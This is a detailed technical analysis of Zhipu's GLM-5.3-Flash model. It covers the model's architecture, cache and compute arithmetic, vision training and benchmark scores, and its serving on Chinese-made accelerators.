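The four numbers in w_in blend the streams into one input for F, the attention or expert step. The four numbers in w_out distribute F's output among the streams, and the 4 × 4 table M mixes the old streams with one another. The computationally heavy step F still runs only once, on a single vector, so a wider path adds little computation.

Without limits on M, this design can make training unstable. Flash has separate hyper-connections around attention and around the experts, so its 45 layers contain 90 mixing steps. Amplifying the streams by 10% at each step would make the signal more than 5,000 times as strong by the end, while weakening them by 10% at each step would leave almost no signal.

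The "manifold-constrained" version, mHC, which DeepSeek's V4 models also use, restricts M to tables without negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. The manifold is the set of all such tables. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of the four streams stays the same. Multiplying two such tables gives another, so both properties hold through all 90 steps. To get such a table, the model starts with positive numbers and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1.

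The streams slow the model somewhat, because it has to move four vectors in and out of memory instead of one. Serving software reduces the slowdown by merging mHC's small calculations with neighbouring ones, although SGLang's guide turns this off on two older AMD accelerators that cannot run the merged version. Zhipu says mHC makes scaling more efficient but gives no separate figure for its effect, so it is unclear how much mHC contributes to Flash's quality.

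### An extra layer that drafts tokens ahead

The download contains one more layer after the 45, which drafts upcoming tokens. Normally a model runs all its layers once per token. With drafting, the small extra layer predicts several tokens in a row, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. The full model keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. After "for i in", the extra layer might draft "range", "(" and "n". If the full model accepts the first two but would have produced "len" third, the pass yields "range", "(" and "len". The check preserves the full model's output, so wrong predictions slow generation but don't lower quality.

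This extra layer also uses attention. For GLM-5.2, Zhipu changed the layer to reuse the indexer's selections and share stored keys and values. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) also lists both changes. Zhipu reports that these changes, together with better training and a more lenient acceptance rule, raised the average yield from 4.56 to 5.47 tokens per pass.

An outside test of Flash gave a lower yield. vcruz305 ran a heavily compressed copy (fewer than three bits per parameter) on a single desktop machine and let the extra layer draft three tokens at a time. The full model accepted 45 of 66 drafted tokens, which works out to about three tokens per pass. The test used only one prompt, and the compression may have affected the drafts.

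Drafting helps most when a server has few users. On four Nvidia GB300 accelerators, vLLM measured 5.15 milliseconds per step for a single user without drafting and 6.64 with three drafted tokens. If each step with drafting produced three tokens, drafting would more than double the speed. With eight users at once, the times were 7.23 and 11.61 milliseconds, so the gain would be smaller. SGLang's suggested settings for heavily loaded servers start with drafting switched off.

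### Checking the savings of 3.01 and 4.44 times

Zhipu calculated the cache figure by dividing each model's KV cache by its number of layers, at two bytes per value. Raschka's gallery gives the cache per token for the four models that Zhipu compared, and the last two columns below follow from his figures. He lists GLM-5.2 instead of GLM-5.3, but the two have the same structure.

| Model | Layers | Cache per token | Cache per token and layer | Cache for 1 million tokens |
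|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45 | 11.69 KiB | 266 bytes | 12.0 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 78 | 93 KiB | 1,221 bytes | 95.2 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 27 KiB | 297 bytes | 27.6 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 | 6.72 KiB | 160 bytes | 6.9 GB |

Each of Flash's 11 sparse layers stores 512 + 32 = 544 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the whole model needs 11,968 bytes per token, or 12.0 gigabytes for a million tokens. The full context window of 1,048,576 tokens takes 12.5 gigabytes. GLM-5.3's total is a little higher than the 90 gigabytes given earlier because it includes the indexer keys.

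By this count, Flash's cache is 4.6 times smaller per layer than GLM-5.3's, while Zhipu states 4.44 times. The difference may depend on whether Zhipu included extras such as the KDA states. For the whole model, the cache is 8.0 times smaller by Raschka's figures and 7.7 times smaller by Zhipu's. The whole-model figure matters more to anyone who runs the model, since a server has to store the cache for every layer.

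Most of the reduction in cache size comes from replacing sparse layers with KDA. If all 45 layers stored 544 numbers per token, the cache would be about four times as large. Having 45 layers instead of 78 reduces it by another factor of 1.7, and most of the remaining reduction comes from dropping the positional numbers and pooling the indexer keys.

The difference can determine whether a long context fits on a machine. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could not run with its full context on a server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators until the project moved much of the cache into ordinary computer memory. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 94 gigabytes on each accelerator, and in this setup every accelerator also needs its own copy of the cache. A million-token cache takes 48 gigabytes even at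 one byte per number, which is too much to fit alongside the weights. On the same server, Flash's weights take up about 41 gigabytes per accelerator, and its cache adds 12 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

These calculations leave out the KDA states, which take up a fixed amount of memory regardless of the text's length. SGLang's guide describes a test on four Nvidia B300 accelerators in which giving up room for 482 saved states made room for 3.7 million more tokens of cache, so one state takes as much space as about 7,700 tokens. This is negligible for a long coding session, but for a short question the state can be larger than the rest of the cache.

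Saved states also make it harder to reuse earlier work. If two requests share their first 50,000 tokens and then differ, a server can keep the KV cache for the shared part and discard the rest. It cannot rewind a KDA state, because each update overwrites part of the previous one. Instead, it has to save copies of the state along the way and start from the latest usable copy. SGLang therefore manages one pool of memory for KV cache and another for states. The state pool can fill up first and limit the number of users even when there is plenty of room for KV cache.

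The reduction in attention computation is harder to reproduce because it depends on text length and the number of heads. Zhipu's figure of 3.01 times is an average per head and per layer. At a million tokens, GLM-5.3's indexers score about 21 million keys for each new token, compared with 2.9 million for Flash's, which is a reduction of about 4.2 times per layer. The KDA layers' calculations make the reduction smaller, so 3.01 is plausible. If both models had the same number of heads per layer, the reduction for the whole model would be 5.2 times.

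Zhipu says Flash needs less attention computation than the other three models in its comparison, but has a slightly larger cache per layer than two recent competitors, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. "Slightly" understates the gap with DeepSeek, since Flash stores about two thirds more per layer. Raschka's figure for DeepSeek leaves out only a small part that does not grow with the text. His figures show a larger cache per layer for Kimi K3 than for Flash, at 297 bytes against 266, probably because he counts 576 numbers for each of K3's full-attention layers. With 512, as in Flash, K3 would come to 264 bytes, slightly less than Flash, as Zhipu says. By either count, Flash's cache for the whole model is less than half the size of K3's, though K3 is a far larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

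### The base model and its 30-trillion-token corpus

The best evidence on whether the model still learns well with this more efficient design is Zhipu's comparison of base models, in which Flash beat GLM-4.5 and was competitive with GLM-5. Zhipu also included the base model of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but doesn't state in its written summary how the two compared.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, Flash needed about 27% less computation to train than GLM-4.5 and less than half as much as GLM-5, which makes the result more impressive.

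| Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 30 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations |

Zhipu changed the architecture and the training data at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It calls the new corpus "optimized" without saying how much is text, code or images. A better selection of training text could explain a large part of the gain. To measure the effect of the architecture alone, Zhipu would have to train a model with GLM-5's layers on Flash's corpus, or the reverse. The base results do rule out a serious loss from using KDA in three quarters of the layers on the tests Zhipu chose.

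However, base-model tests often use short texts, and the risk of linear attention is in long ones. Moonshot's adoption of the combination for a model almost nine times the size of Flash is stronger evidence that it works on long texts. Zhipu plans to scale the recipe up but has been slower to do so. GLM-5.4, which Raschka's gallery dates to 23 November, still has 78 sparse layers and no linear attention. It runs 28 of those layers twice for each token, and Raschka estimates its growing cache at 93 KiB per token, the same as GLM-5.2's.

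## Built-in vision and its use in coding

Flash can process images, unlike GLM-5.3, which can write a web page but cannot process a picture of the result. Zhipu trained Flash to use this ability while programming, so it can view a page it has built and correct what looks wrong. In Zhipu's own tests, Flash is strong on charts and documents and weaker on basic visual skills. It ranks 54th of 73 models on an independent leaderboard, where it does worst at locating objects and text within an image.

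### What "native" means

A natively multimodal model learns from images and video during pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. Developers can instead attach a vision module to a finished text model, which can take very little training. *GLM-5.2-Vision (NVFP4)*, from the AI hosting company Baseten, joins GLM-5.2 to a vision encoder from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and leaves every parameter of both unchanged, so GLM-5.2 itself learned nothing from images. Baseten trained only the part that converts the encoder's output into vectors GLM-5.2 can use. That part has 49.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth of a percent of GLM-5.2's total.

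Images and video also shaped Flash's language layers, so those layers could learn, for example, how a margin setting in code relates to a gap on the screen. It is unclear how much they learned this way. Nvidia's catalogue page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists the amounts of image and video data as undisclosed, and Zhipu has not compared Flash with a version that had vision added afterwards.

Zhipu released an earlier coding model with vision, GLM-5V-Turbo, in April 2026. It was built for visual programming, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu expands AI agent push with new vision-capable coding model* (2026). LatePost seems to have overlooked GLM-5V-Turbo when it called Flash the first new multimodal model since Zhipu's turn to coding. Zhipu itself calls Flash the first "native" multimodal model in the GLM-5 series.

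Flash accepts text, images, video and files, and a prompt can mix them in any order. It returns only text, up to 128,000 tokens at a time. To produce a slide deck or a 3D model, it has to write code or call a tool that creates the file.

### How an image becomes tokens

The vision encoder is a small, separate network. In vcruz305's converted version, it has 24 layers and is 1.13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is about 0.56 billion parameters, less than 0.2% of the whole model.

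Zhipu's older GLM-4.6V-Flash shows how such an encoder works. Its settings appear in *GLM-4.6V-Flash / preprocessor_config.json*, copied by danielplominski (2026), but GLM-5.3-Flash may use different sizes.

1. The software cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch contains 588 numbers.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then combine information across patches, for example those that together show a button.
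3. A component called the merger combines each block of 2 × 2 patches into one vector of the length the language layers use.
4. These vectors take the place of placeholder tokens in the prompt and go through the language layers with the text.

A screenshot of 1,400 × 840 pixels gives 100 × 60 = 6,000 patches, which the merger reduces to 1,500 tokens. Flash's context window could hold almost 700 such screenshots if it contained nothing else.

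Video uses far more tokens than still images. GLM-4.6V-Flash processes frames in pairs, so a minute of video at two frames per second and the same resolution would take 60 × 1,500 = 90,000 tokens. Less than twelve minutes would fill the context window, so longer videos need fewer frames per second or a lower resolution. According to vLLM, Flash uses the same placeholder token for video frames as for still images, with markers at the start and end of the video.

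People who run the model themselves cannot always use its vision. vLLM's newer program for preparing requests and one of its faster configurations for Nvidia H200 accelerators handle only text for Flash. Zhipu also removed image support by mistake at launch, when it updated the template that arranges messages into a prompt. It restored image support after a user asked about it in the *GLM-5.3-Flash* discussion on Hugging Face.

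### Training the model to check its own work

Zhipu put vision into a coding model because many faults appear only on the screen. For example, the code for a web shop can pass every automated test while a cookie banner covers the "Pay" button. In *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Zhipu outlines how it trained the model to notice such faults.

Training began with synthetic tasks in which the model has to work in a live environment, view what its code produces and revise it over several rounds. Each attempt's record contains the code, the rendered results and the corrections, so the model can learn from it when to look as well as what to write. The model would waste tokens if it checked the result after every small edit, but early mistakes would spread if it waited until the end.

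For web interfaces, Zhipu also "explored" reinforcement learning with feedback from the environment, in which the running page helps determine the score. If the model builds a registration form, for instance, it could earn a higher score when the form opens and accepts an address. Zhipu has not published its scoring rules, and the word "explored" does not show how much this method contributed to the finished model.

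Zhipu also had AI agents check the results by following the steps of real users. In a web shop, an agent might search for a product, put it in the basket, go back to change the quantity and then pay. This can reveal a basket that empties when the user goes back, a fault that no single screenshot shows. If the agent misses a fault, such as overlapping text, training rewards pages that have it. Zhipu tested the graders for GLM-5.3 before relying on them, but does not say whether it did the same with these agents.

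Zhipu does not give the number of tasks or a comparison with and without these methods. *GLM-5.3-Flash* notes that the technical report cited on the model card dates from February and covers the original GLM-5, so it provides neither.

### From a screenshot to a corrected page

Zhipu suggests a prompt in which the user supplies screenshots of a product and asks Flash to recreate it as a working web application. The prompt also tells the model to compare its pages with the originals and list any remaining differences. Suppose a programmer sends a screenshot of a bakery's order page, with three cakes side by side and a basket counter in the corner. The work could go like this:

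1. Flash identifies the parts of the page: a header, three product cards with the same structure, and the counter. It writes one piece of code for a card and uses it three times.
2. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools, saves the files and opens the page in a browser.
3. Flash requests a screenshot. The encoder turns it into tokens, and the prompt now contains both the original and the copy.
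4. Comparing the two, Flash finds that the third cake has slipped onto a second row because the cards are too wide. It reduces their width in the code.
5. A new screenshot shows three cakes in one row. Flash then clicks "Add to basket", and the counter stays at 0.
6. Flash finds that the button does not update the counter, corrects the code and clicks again. The counter changes to 1.
7. Flash reports what still differs, such as a font that it could not identify.

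A text-only model could write the same first draft and find the counter fault by reading values from the browser. It would have more trouble with the layout problem, because someone would have to describe it in words or measure it with a program.

The comparison in step 4 works only if the model detects the difference. A cake in the wrong row is easy to spot, but the model may miss a logo that is four pixels too far left, because one token would cover 28 × 28 pixels at GLM-4.6V-Flash's settings. To catch such small errors, a harness can add a program that subtracts one image from the other or reads exact positions from the browser.

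### Zhipu's vision and document scores

Zhipu published results for six vision tests, which the software company Unsloth reprints in its guide, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. GLM-5.2 has no scores because it cannot process images.

| Test | Subject | Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Vision-Exp | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | Documents | 62.4 | 57.9 | 48.9 | – | – |
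| CharXiv Reasoning, with tools | Scientific charts | 89.4 | 80.4 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Chartography, with tools | Charts | 78.0 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| BabyVision | Basic visual skills | 53.4 | 35.1 | 46.8 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| MVBench | Video | 77.8 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| MMVU | Video | 80.5 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 82.3 |

GLM-5.3-Flash beats DeepSeek's model on all six tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on five. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash is better at video and scores far higher on BabyVision. Eden AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmark vs Gemini, DeepSeek & GPT-5.6* concludes that Gemini is the safer choice for photographs and video, and that GLM suits charts, invoices, forms and scanned documents.

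Part of the lead over DeepSeek may come from image resolution. DeepSeek bills at most 384 tokens per image, according to Eden AI. If its model also receives no more than that, it gets much less detail from charts than a model that uses 1,500 tokens for a screenshot.

Zhipu gives detailed test conditions only for BabyVision. It enlarged images where necessary to make the shorter side at least 1,500 pixels, and it allowed a context of 164,000 tokens. It says the other models' tests used the same resizing. A square image of that size would take nearly 3,000 tokens at GLM-4.6V-Flash's settings, so users who send small images may get worse results. In the two chart tests, the models had tools, which could include a program that crops and magnifies part of a chart, so those scores measure the model and its tools together.

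Zhipu published no score for computer use, in which a model operates programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OSWorld, for example, tests this by having a model complete tasks on a real desktop.

### Independent tests of images and documents

Roboflow (2026), which sells computer-vision software, tests many models on the same real-world images and compares their answers with known correct ones. In its results of 19 November, Flash scored 55.8% overall, while the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, scored 91.0%.

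| Task | Flash's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what an image shows | 84.4% | 40 of 73 |
| Counting objects | 55.4% | 51 of 73 |
| Reading text | 55.4% | 48 of 57 |
| Reasoning about an image | 51.0% | 49 of 73 |
| Locating objects | 33.1% | 65 of 73 |

These scores come from a single run, with the model set to think briefly where Roboflow offered a choice, although Zhipu recommends the maximum setting. More thinking raised the reasoning score to 59.6% but left the text score almost unchanged, at 55.3%. The ranking also includes newer models than the ones Zhipu chose for comparison, which lowers Flash's position.

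Flash scored 81.5% at transcribing text in images but only 18.6% at marking where the text was. So it often recognises what an image contains but can't locate it precisely. This matters for visual coding, where the model has to judge whether two elements line up. Flash may do better on screenshots, which are cleaner than photographs.

Scores varied even more on documents. ExtractBench, a test from the software company LlamaIndex, has a model extract structured data from a file in one attempt, such as the number, date and total from an invoice. Flash averaged 80.75, with 96.30 on short documents and 51.56 on medium ones, according to Qubrid AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmarks* (2026). If the test had only these two groups, about two thirds of the documents were short, and a company with mostly longer files should expect scores far below the average.

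Qubrid AI, which sells access to Flash, recommends splitting longer documents before extraction. This works for a stack of separate receipts but is riskier for a contract in which page 9 changes a definition on page 2, because the model may process the two pages separately.

The ExtractBench result supports Eden AI's advice to use Flash for invoices when the files are short, but Flash scored only 47.4% when Roboflow asked it to read a single value from an image. The two tests may differ in image quality, or ExtractBench's files may contain text that software can read directly. A company that works from photographed receipts should test the model on its own images first.

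### Claims that rest on demonstrations

Zhipu also presents Flash as a tool for editing video, building 3D scenes, reproducing mechanical parts, making games and operating desktop programs. For each use, it describes what the model can do and suggests a prompt, but it reports no success rate. *Model Overview*, Zhipu's later documentation that also covers a newer variant called FlashX, repeats these claims without adding scores.

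The video tests measure whether a model understands a clip, which is only part of editing one. Zhipu's sample task is to cut raw footage into a 90-second recap of a product launch, with subtitles, music and the right name for each speaker. Zhipu says Flash can follow speech as well as pictures "in an Agent environment", but the model has no audio input, so it presumably needs a separate program to transcribe the speech. Errors in the transcript would carry over into the subtitles.

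For 3D scenes, Flash writes instructions for the design program Blender, renders the scene from fixed camera positions and corrects what looks wrong. In its sample prompt, Zhipu asks for at least four such rounds to furnish a restaurant. Small errors matter little here, since a chair a few centimetres out of place still looks fine.

Small errors matter more in mechanical parts. Flash writes Python code for a part based on drawings or photographs, then compares renderings of the part with the originals. A bolt hole two millimetres off could look correct in every rendering and still make the part useless. In its prompt, Zhipu tells Flash to list any dimensions it had to assume, so an engineer can check those first. Flash scores low on locating things in images, which is a reason to measure the other dimensions too.

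## Serving the model on 100,000 Chinese-made chips

Zhipu says that all requests to its own Flash service, during the Ox Alpha trial and since the release, run on accelerators made in China. An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend. The claim does not cover other companies that host the model. It is believable, but the number of chips is harder to confirm, and Zhipu has published almost nothing that would let outsiders check whether the Chinese chips produce tokens about as cheaply as Nvidia's, as it claims.

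### How many chips, according to Zhipu

Zhipu's English release document, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes a system that works across "tens of thousands of domestically developed accelerators" and never mentions 100,000. The financial site Eastmoney quoted parts of Zhipu's Chinese announcement of 26 August. Those passages give no number, but Zhipu says in them that it developed the high-bandwidth network between the chips itself.

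The figure of 100,000 appeared the next morning. Zhipu confirmed to Yicai that 100,000 domestic chips carry all of Flash's online traffic, as 吕 reported. According to *STAR Market Daily*'s *10万张国产算力卡扛起“牛来”* (2026), this applies to both the trial and the service after the release. LatePost reported more than 100,000 chips, and 龙 attributed that figure to Zhipu's technical document, although the English version gives 100,000. At its half-year results briefing on 31 August, Zhipu said it had achieved inference on a "100,000-level" number of domestic chips, according to 金融界's *智谱：下一代模型仍扩大基座规模，国产芯片推理成本下降80%* (2026).

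Both numbers could be right. The larger one may cover all of Zhipu's inference on Chinese chips, with Flash using only some of them. The difference could also come from how Zhipu counts chips, which it has not explained. Each Huawei Ascend 910C package contains two processor dies, and software treats each die as a separate device, so 50,000 packages could count as 100,000 devices.

### The possible suppliers

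Zhipu has not named any chip or manufacturer. LatePost reported that the suppliers may be Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and Zhipu did not comment. *STAR Market Daily* heard the same three names from its own contacts, but also said only that the chips "may" come from them. The two outlets could have had the same source, and neither gave each supplier's share.

In *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, Alderson assumes the chips come from Huawei, the only supplier he considers plausible at this scale, but he adds that nobody has confirmed the supplier.

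Zhipu's software would allow any of the three. The company adapted the original GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* reports that the company says Flash can run on all Chinese AI chips.

Zhipu stores some of Flash's cached data in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. This is weak evidence that some of its chips are newer ones that support FP8, such as Huawei's 950 series. Huawei's older Ascend 910 calculates with 8-bit integers (INT8) and 16-bit numbers but has no dedicated support for FP8, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Zhipu could still be using the 910, however, because software can store numbers in FP8 and convert them before calculating.

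### Why memory is the bottleneck

Zhipu says its chips are limited mainly by how much data their memory can hold and how fast they can read it, especially with contexts of up to a million tokens. Alderson estimates that a 910C reads about 3 terabytes per second and is about 60% as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, though he warns that reliable figures are hard to find. He puts its memory at 96 gigabytes. The *GLM-5.3-Flash* guide from vLLM-Ascend, the version of vLLM for Huawei's chips, lists 128 gigabytes per accelerator for Huawei's Atlas 800I A3 server.

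An A3 server has eight accelerators, which software treats as 16 devices with 64 gigabytes each. Flash's weights take 329 gigabytes, or about 21 per device. If the server uses 92% of its memory, as in vLLM-Ascend's settings, about 38 gigabytes per device remain for everything else. The KV cache for one full context window takes 12.5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With the simplest way of dividing the model across devices, every device needs its own copy of that cache, so the whole server can hold only three full-length conversations at once.

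Too little capacity also makes a shortage of bandwidth worse, because fewer users share each read of the parameters. If the router picked experts at random and each parameter took one byte, a server with three users would read about 11 gigabytes of parameters for each token it generated, compared with 1.25 gigabytes for a server with 256 users.

Each user's cache has to be read separately. At the end of a full context window, Flash's indexers read about 262,000 keys in each of 11 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.7 gigabytes per token for each user. Raschka's *GLM-5.2 IndexShare* says that reducing the indexers' computation in the older model did not shrink the cache in the same proportion, so the cache still required substantial memory and data transfer.

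vLLM-Ascend's settings for the A3 allow the full million tokens on one server. The older A2 has half as much memory per accelerator, so its settings use two servers and stop at about 133,000 tokens.

### Using fewer bits

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. Zhipu uses a scheme called W8A8, in which both the weights and the activations (the intermediate results inside the model) have 8 bits. With INT8, the software divides each number x by a scale s and rounds the result to a whole number q between −127 and 127:

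q = round(x / s), so that x ≈ s · q

With a scale of 0.02, for example, the number 0.617 becomes 31, which stands for 0.62. Storing numbers as 8-bit integers instead of in 16 bits halves the memory they take up and the amount of data the chip has to read. The chip can also multiply 8-bit integers directly, which is faster than 16-bit arithmetic.

The scale has to be big enough to cover unusually large values, which makes many small values round to zero. For GLM-5, Zhipu used QuaRot, a method that spreads large values over many numbers before rounding. Zhipu also compressed GLM-5's experts to 4 bits so that the model's about 750 billion parameters would fit on one Huawei server. Flash is less than half as large, so Zhipu can keep its experts at 8 bits and lose less precision.

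Zhipu stores cached data in a mix of INT8, FP8 and the 16-bit format BF16, but it doesn't state which data uses which format. The KDA states probably need the most precision, because each update builds on the last and rounding errors can accumulate. In the A3 example, storing each cached value in one byte would make room for six full-length conversations instead of three.

In SGLang's tests on Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, 8-bit FP8 caches held about 1.8 times as many tokens as BF16 caches in the same space and raised throughput by 2.9% to 5.7%, according to its *GLM-5.3-Flash* guide. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not measurably change. Those problems are short, so they do not test whether an 8-bit cache harms recall over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

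### Dividing the model within a server

With tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of a layer's matrices, calculate at the same time and combine their results. Zhipu uses this within a server for the linear-attention layers and for the LM head, the model's last matrix, which gives each vocabulary entry a score. Tensor parallelism suits KDA because each attention head has its own state. If a layer had 64 heads, 16 chips could hold four states each, without duplicating any.

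The sparse layers do not divide as neatly, because all their heads share the same compressed vectors. Eight-way tensor parallelism therefore keeps eight copies of the cache, according to llm-d, an open-source project for serving models on large clusters. This may be why Zhipu lists tensor parallelism only for the linear-attention layers and the LM head.

Servers can instead divide users among small groups of devices. In vLLM-Ascend's settings for generating answers on an A3, the 16 devices work in eight pairs. Each conversation's cache is then stored twice instead of 16 times, while the experts remain spread over all 16 devices. With one-byte caches, this would let the example server hold roughly 40 full-length conversations instead of six.

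### ReplaySSM: writing the state less often

A chip running a KDA layer normally reads the layer's state, updates it and writes it back for every token. *ReplaySSM*, a post on the computer scientist Tri Dao's website, describes a way to skip most of the writing. The chip leaves the old state S₀ unchanged and keeps a short list of the keys and values that have arrived since. It calculates each output directly from the two:

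yₜ = a S₀ qₜ + Σ sⱼ (kⱼ · qₜ) vⱼ

The numbers a and sⱼ measure how much the old state and each recent entry have faded. When the list is full, the chip merges the list into the state and writes the result to memory once. This formula is for Mamba-2, a simpler relative of KDA. Models that erase old content, as KDA does, need an extra correction.

For a state of 128 × 128 numbers at four bytes each, the usual method moves about 132 kilobytes per head per token. With 16 entries in the list, ReplaySSM moves about 75 kilobytes. It produces the same output apart from tiny rounding differences.

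The list also lets the server undo recent steps. If the full model rejects a drafted token, the server deletes that token's entry instead of restoring a saved copy of the state. In tests on Nvidia B300 accelerators, ReplaySSM made ordinary decoding up to 1.43 times as fast for large mixture-of-experts models. With drafting, it reached 1.87 to 1.96 times the ordinary speed. Zhipu has not published its own gain from the method, which could be larger on chips with less bandwidth, or smaller if the extra calculations take longer there.

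### Layer Split: each chip keeps only some layers' caches

With Layer Split, each chip permanently stores the caches of only some layers, rather than a complete copy, and sends them to the other chips just before they are needed. If four chips shared the 11 sparse layers, for example, each would store the caches of two or three layers instead of all 11.

Layer Split requires more communication between chips. According to the news page SOURCE // NEWS, Zhipu keeps most of this from adding delay by sending a layer's cache while the indexer is still choosing which tokens to read. The chips need the indexer's cache before the indexer can start, but it is an eighth the size of the layer's cache. With GLM-5.1, Layer Split raised throughput by 10% to 132% on requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, with the largest gains on the longest requests. These figures are for requests with 90% of the input already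 in the cache, which is realistic for coding agents.

Layer Split probably helps most while the model is processing a prompt, because one transfer of a layer's cache can then be used for thousands of tokens. One sparse layer's cache for a million tokens is about 1.1 gigabytes, which would be too slow to send for each new token of an answer.

### Separate pools for images, prompts and answers

Zhipu also divides its cluster by task, in what it calls an Encode–Prefill–Decode architecture. Suppose a programmer sends a screenshot with 50,000 tokens of code and asks for a correction:

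1. A chip in the encoding pool turns the screenshot into vectors.
2. The prefill pool processes the vectors and the code, thousands of tokens at a time, and builds the KV cache and the KDA states.
3. The cache and states move over the network to the decode pool, which writes the answer token by token.

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for many tokens at once. Decode mostly needs bandwidth and room for caches. If both ran on the same chips, one user's long prompt could interrupt other users' answers. With separate pools of chips, Zhipu can add prefill chips when prompts get longer without adding decode chips. According to Alderson, Huawei has designed its 950 series for the same division, with one version for prefill and another with faster memory for decode.

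SGLang tested part of this approach on four GB300 accelerators by moving image and video encoding into a separate process. When several users sent long videos, the longest pause while the model was writing an answer fell from 5.53 seconds to 1.79 seconds. SGLang's separation of prefill and decode for Flash is still a preview, tested only with placeholder weights. vLLM-Ascend has settings for the same separation on A3 servers, but they allow only one image per prompt and no video. Zhipu's production system therefore seems to be ahead of the public software, which makes its results hard to reproduce.

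### An engine built on SGLang, with help from GLM-5.3

Zhipu built its own inference engine on top of SGLang to run all these methods. The engine groups requests to run together, manages the memory and starts the kernels, small programs that perform individual calculations on the chip. Code written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run directly on Huawei's, and each new kind of layer needs kernels that suit the hardware.

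*GLM-5* describes Zhipu's earlier work on adapting a model to Huawei's chips. Zhipu combined the indexer's steps into one kernel, instead of using separate kernels that each write their result to memory for the next one to read. This let the chip calculate while it was still fetching data. Another kernel replaced 13 small operations that prepare data for attention.

An agent based on GLM-5.3 helped Zhipu's engineers write and optimise kernels for Flash, find bottlenecks and improve the rest of the serving software. This work suits an AI agent because it can test each attempt automatically, by checking the kernel's output against a reference and timing it. Zhipu calls this a feedback loop in which the model helped optimise the system that serves it, although the model that helped was the larger GLM-5.3 and the system serves Flash. The company doesn't state how many kernels the agent wrote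 or how much of the speed-up came from them.

### How much work each chip did

If 100,000 chips handled the trial's 62 trillion tokens in a week, each processed an average of 620 million tokens, or about 1,025 per second. The trial lasted closer to six days, which raises the average to about 1,200 per second. With 50,000 chips, the average would be twice as high.

Most of those tokens were probably input. SGLang ran a simulated coding-agent workload on Flash with four B300 accelerators, which processed 227,019 tokens per second in total. Only 1,642 of these were output, and 92% of the input was already in the cache. With the same proportions, 1,000 tokens per second on one of Zhipu's chips would break down like this:

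| Type of token | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 915 |
| New input | 78 |
| Output | 7 |

That is a light load for a 910C. Processing 85 new tokens a second takes about 3 trillion operations a second, 0.2% of what Alderson estimates the chip can do with INT8. Without any caching, the share would be about 2%. Attention, drafting and images add some work. Even reading 11 gigabytes for each output token would use less than 3% of the chip's bandwidth. At the rate SGLang measured, about 2,000 B300s could have handled the trial's average traffic.

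The trial traffic does not prove that Zhipu used 100,000 chips, because the company could have served it with far fewer. Zhipu may have kept many chips in reserve for busy hours, when some users still reported overload, or used some for its other models.

At the start of the trial, OpenCode announced a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, which is a better guide to what the cluster might do at full load. That works out to about 11,600 tokens per second for each of the 100,000 chips, roughly a fifth of SGLang's figure for a B300. This rate is plausible for older or weaker chips, but the trial did not test it.

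### The threefold speed-up and cost parity with Nvidia

Zhipu says it tripled end-to-end serving performance compared with its "initial baseline on the same hardware". A threefold gain is believable, since a new model often starts with unsuitable kernels on unfamiliar chips. Even on Nvidia's chips, SGLang raised Flash's total throughput by 26% just by changing settings. But Zhipu published neither the old speed nor the new one, so the gain shows how much its software improved but not whether the system is now fast.

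Zhipu's larger claim is "hardware efficiency and per-token cost comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". Hardware efficiency often means the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. If Zhipu means this, a chip with 60% of the H100's theoretical speed could match the H100's efficiency and still produce 40% fewer tokens per second.

Cost per token is a chip's hourly cost divided by the tokens it produces in an hour. To match an H100 in this example, the Chinese chip would have to cost at most 60% as much per hour. To match a B300, it would have to cost at most about a fifth as much per hour, even if it reached the 11,600 tokens per second implied by OpenCode's announcement. Matching an older Nvidia chip is therefore much easier than matching a current one, and "mainstream" could mean either.

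The result also depends on how fast each user's answer appears. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* reports that the MI355X, an accelerator from Nvidia's competitor AMD, processes 10,382 tokens per second in total when each user receives 50 per second, at US$0.04 per million tokens. At 100 per user, the total falls to 3,095 and the cost rises to US$0.13.

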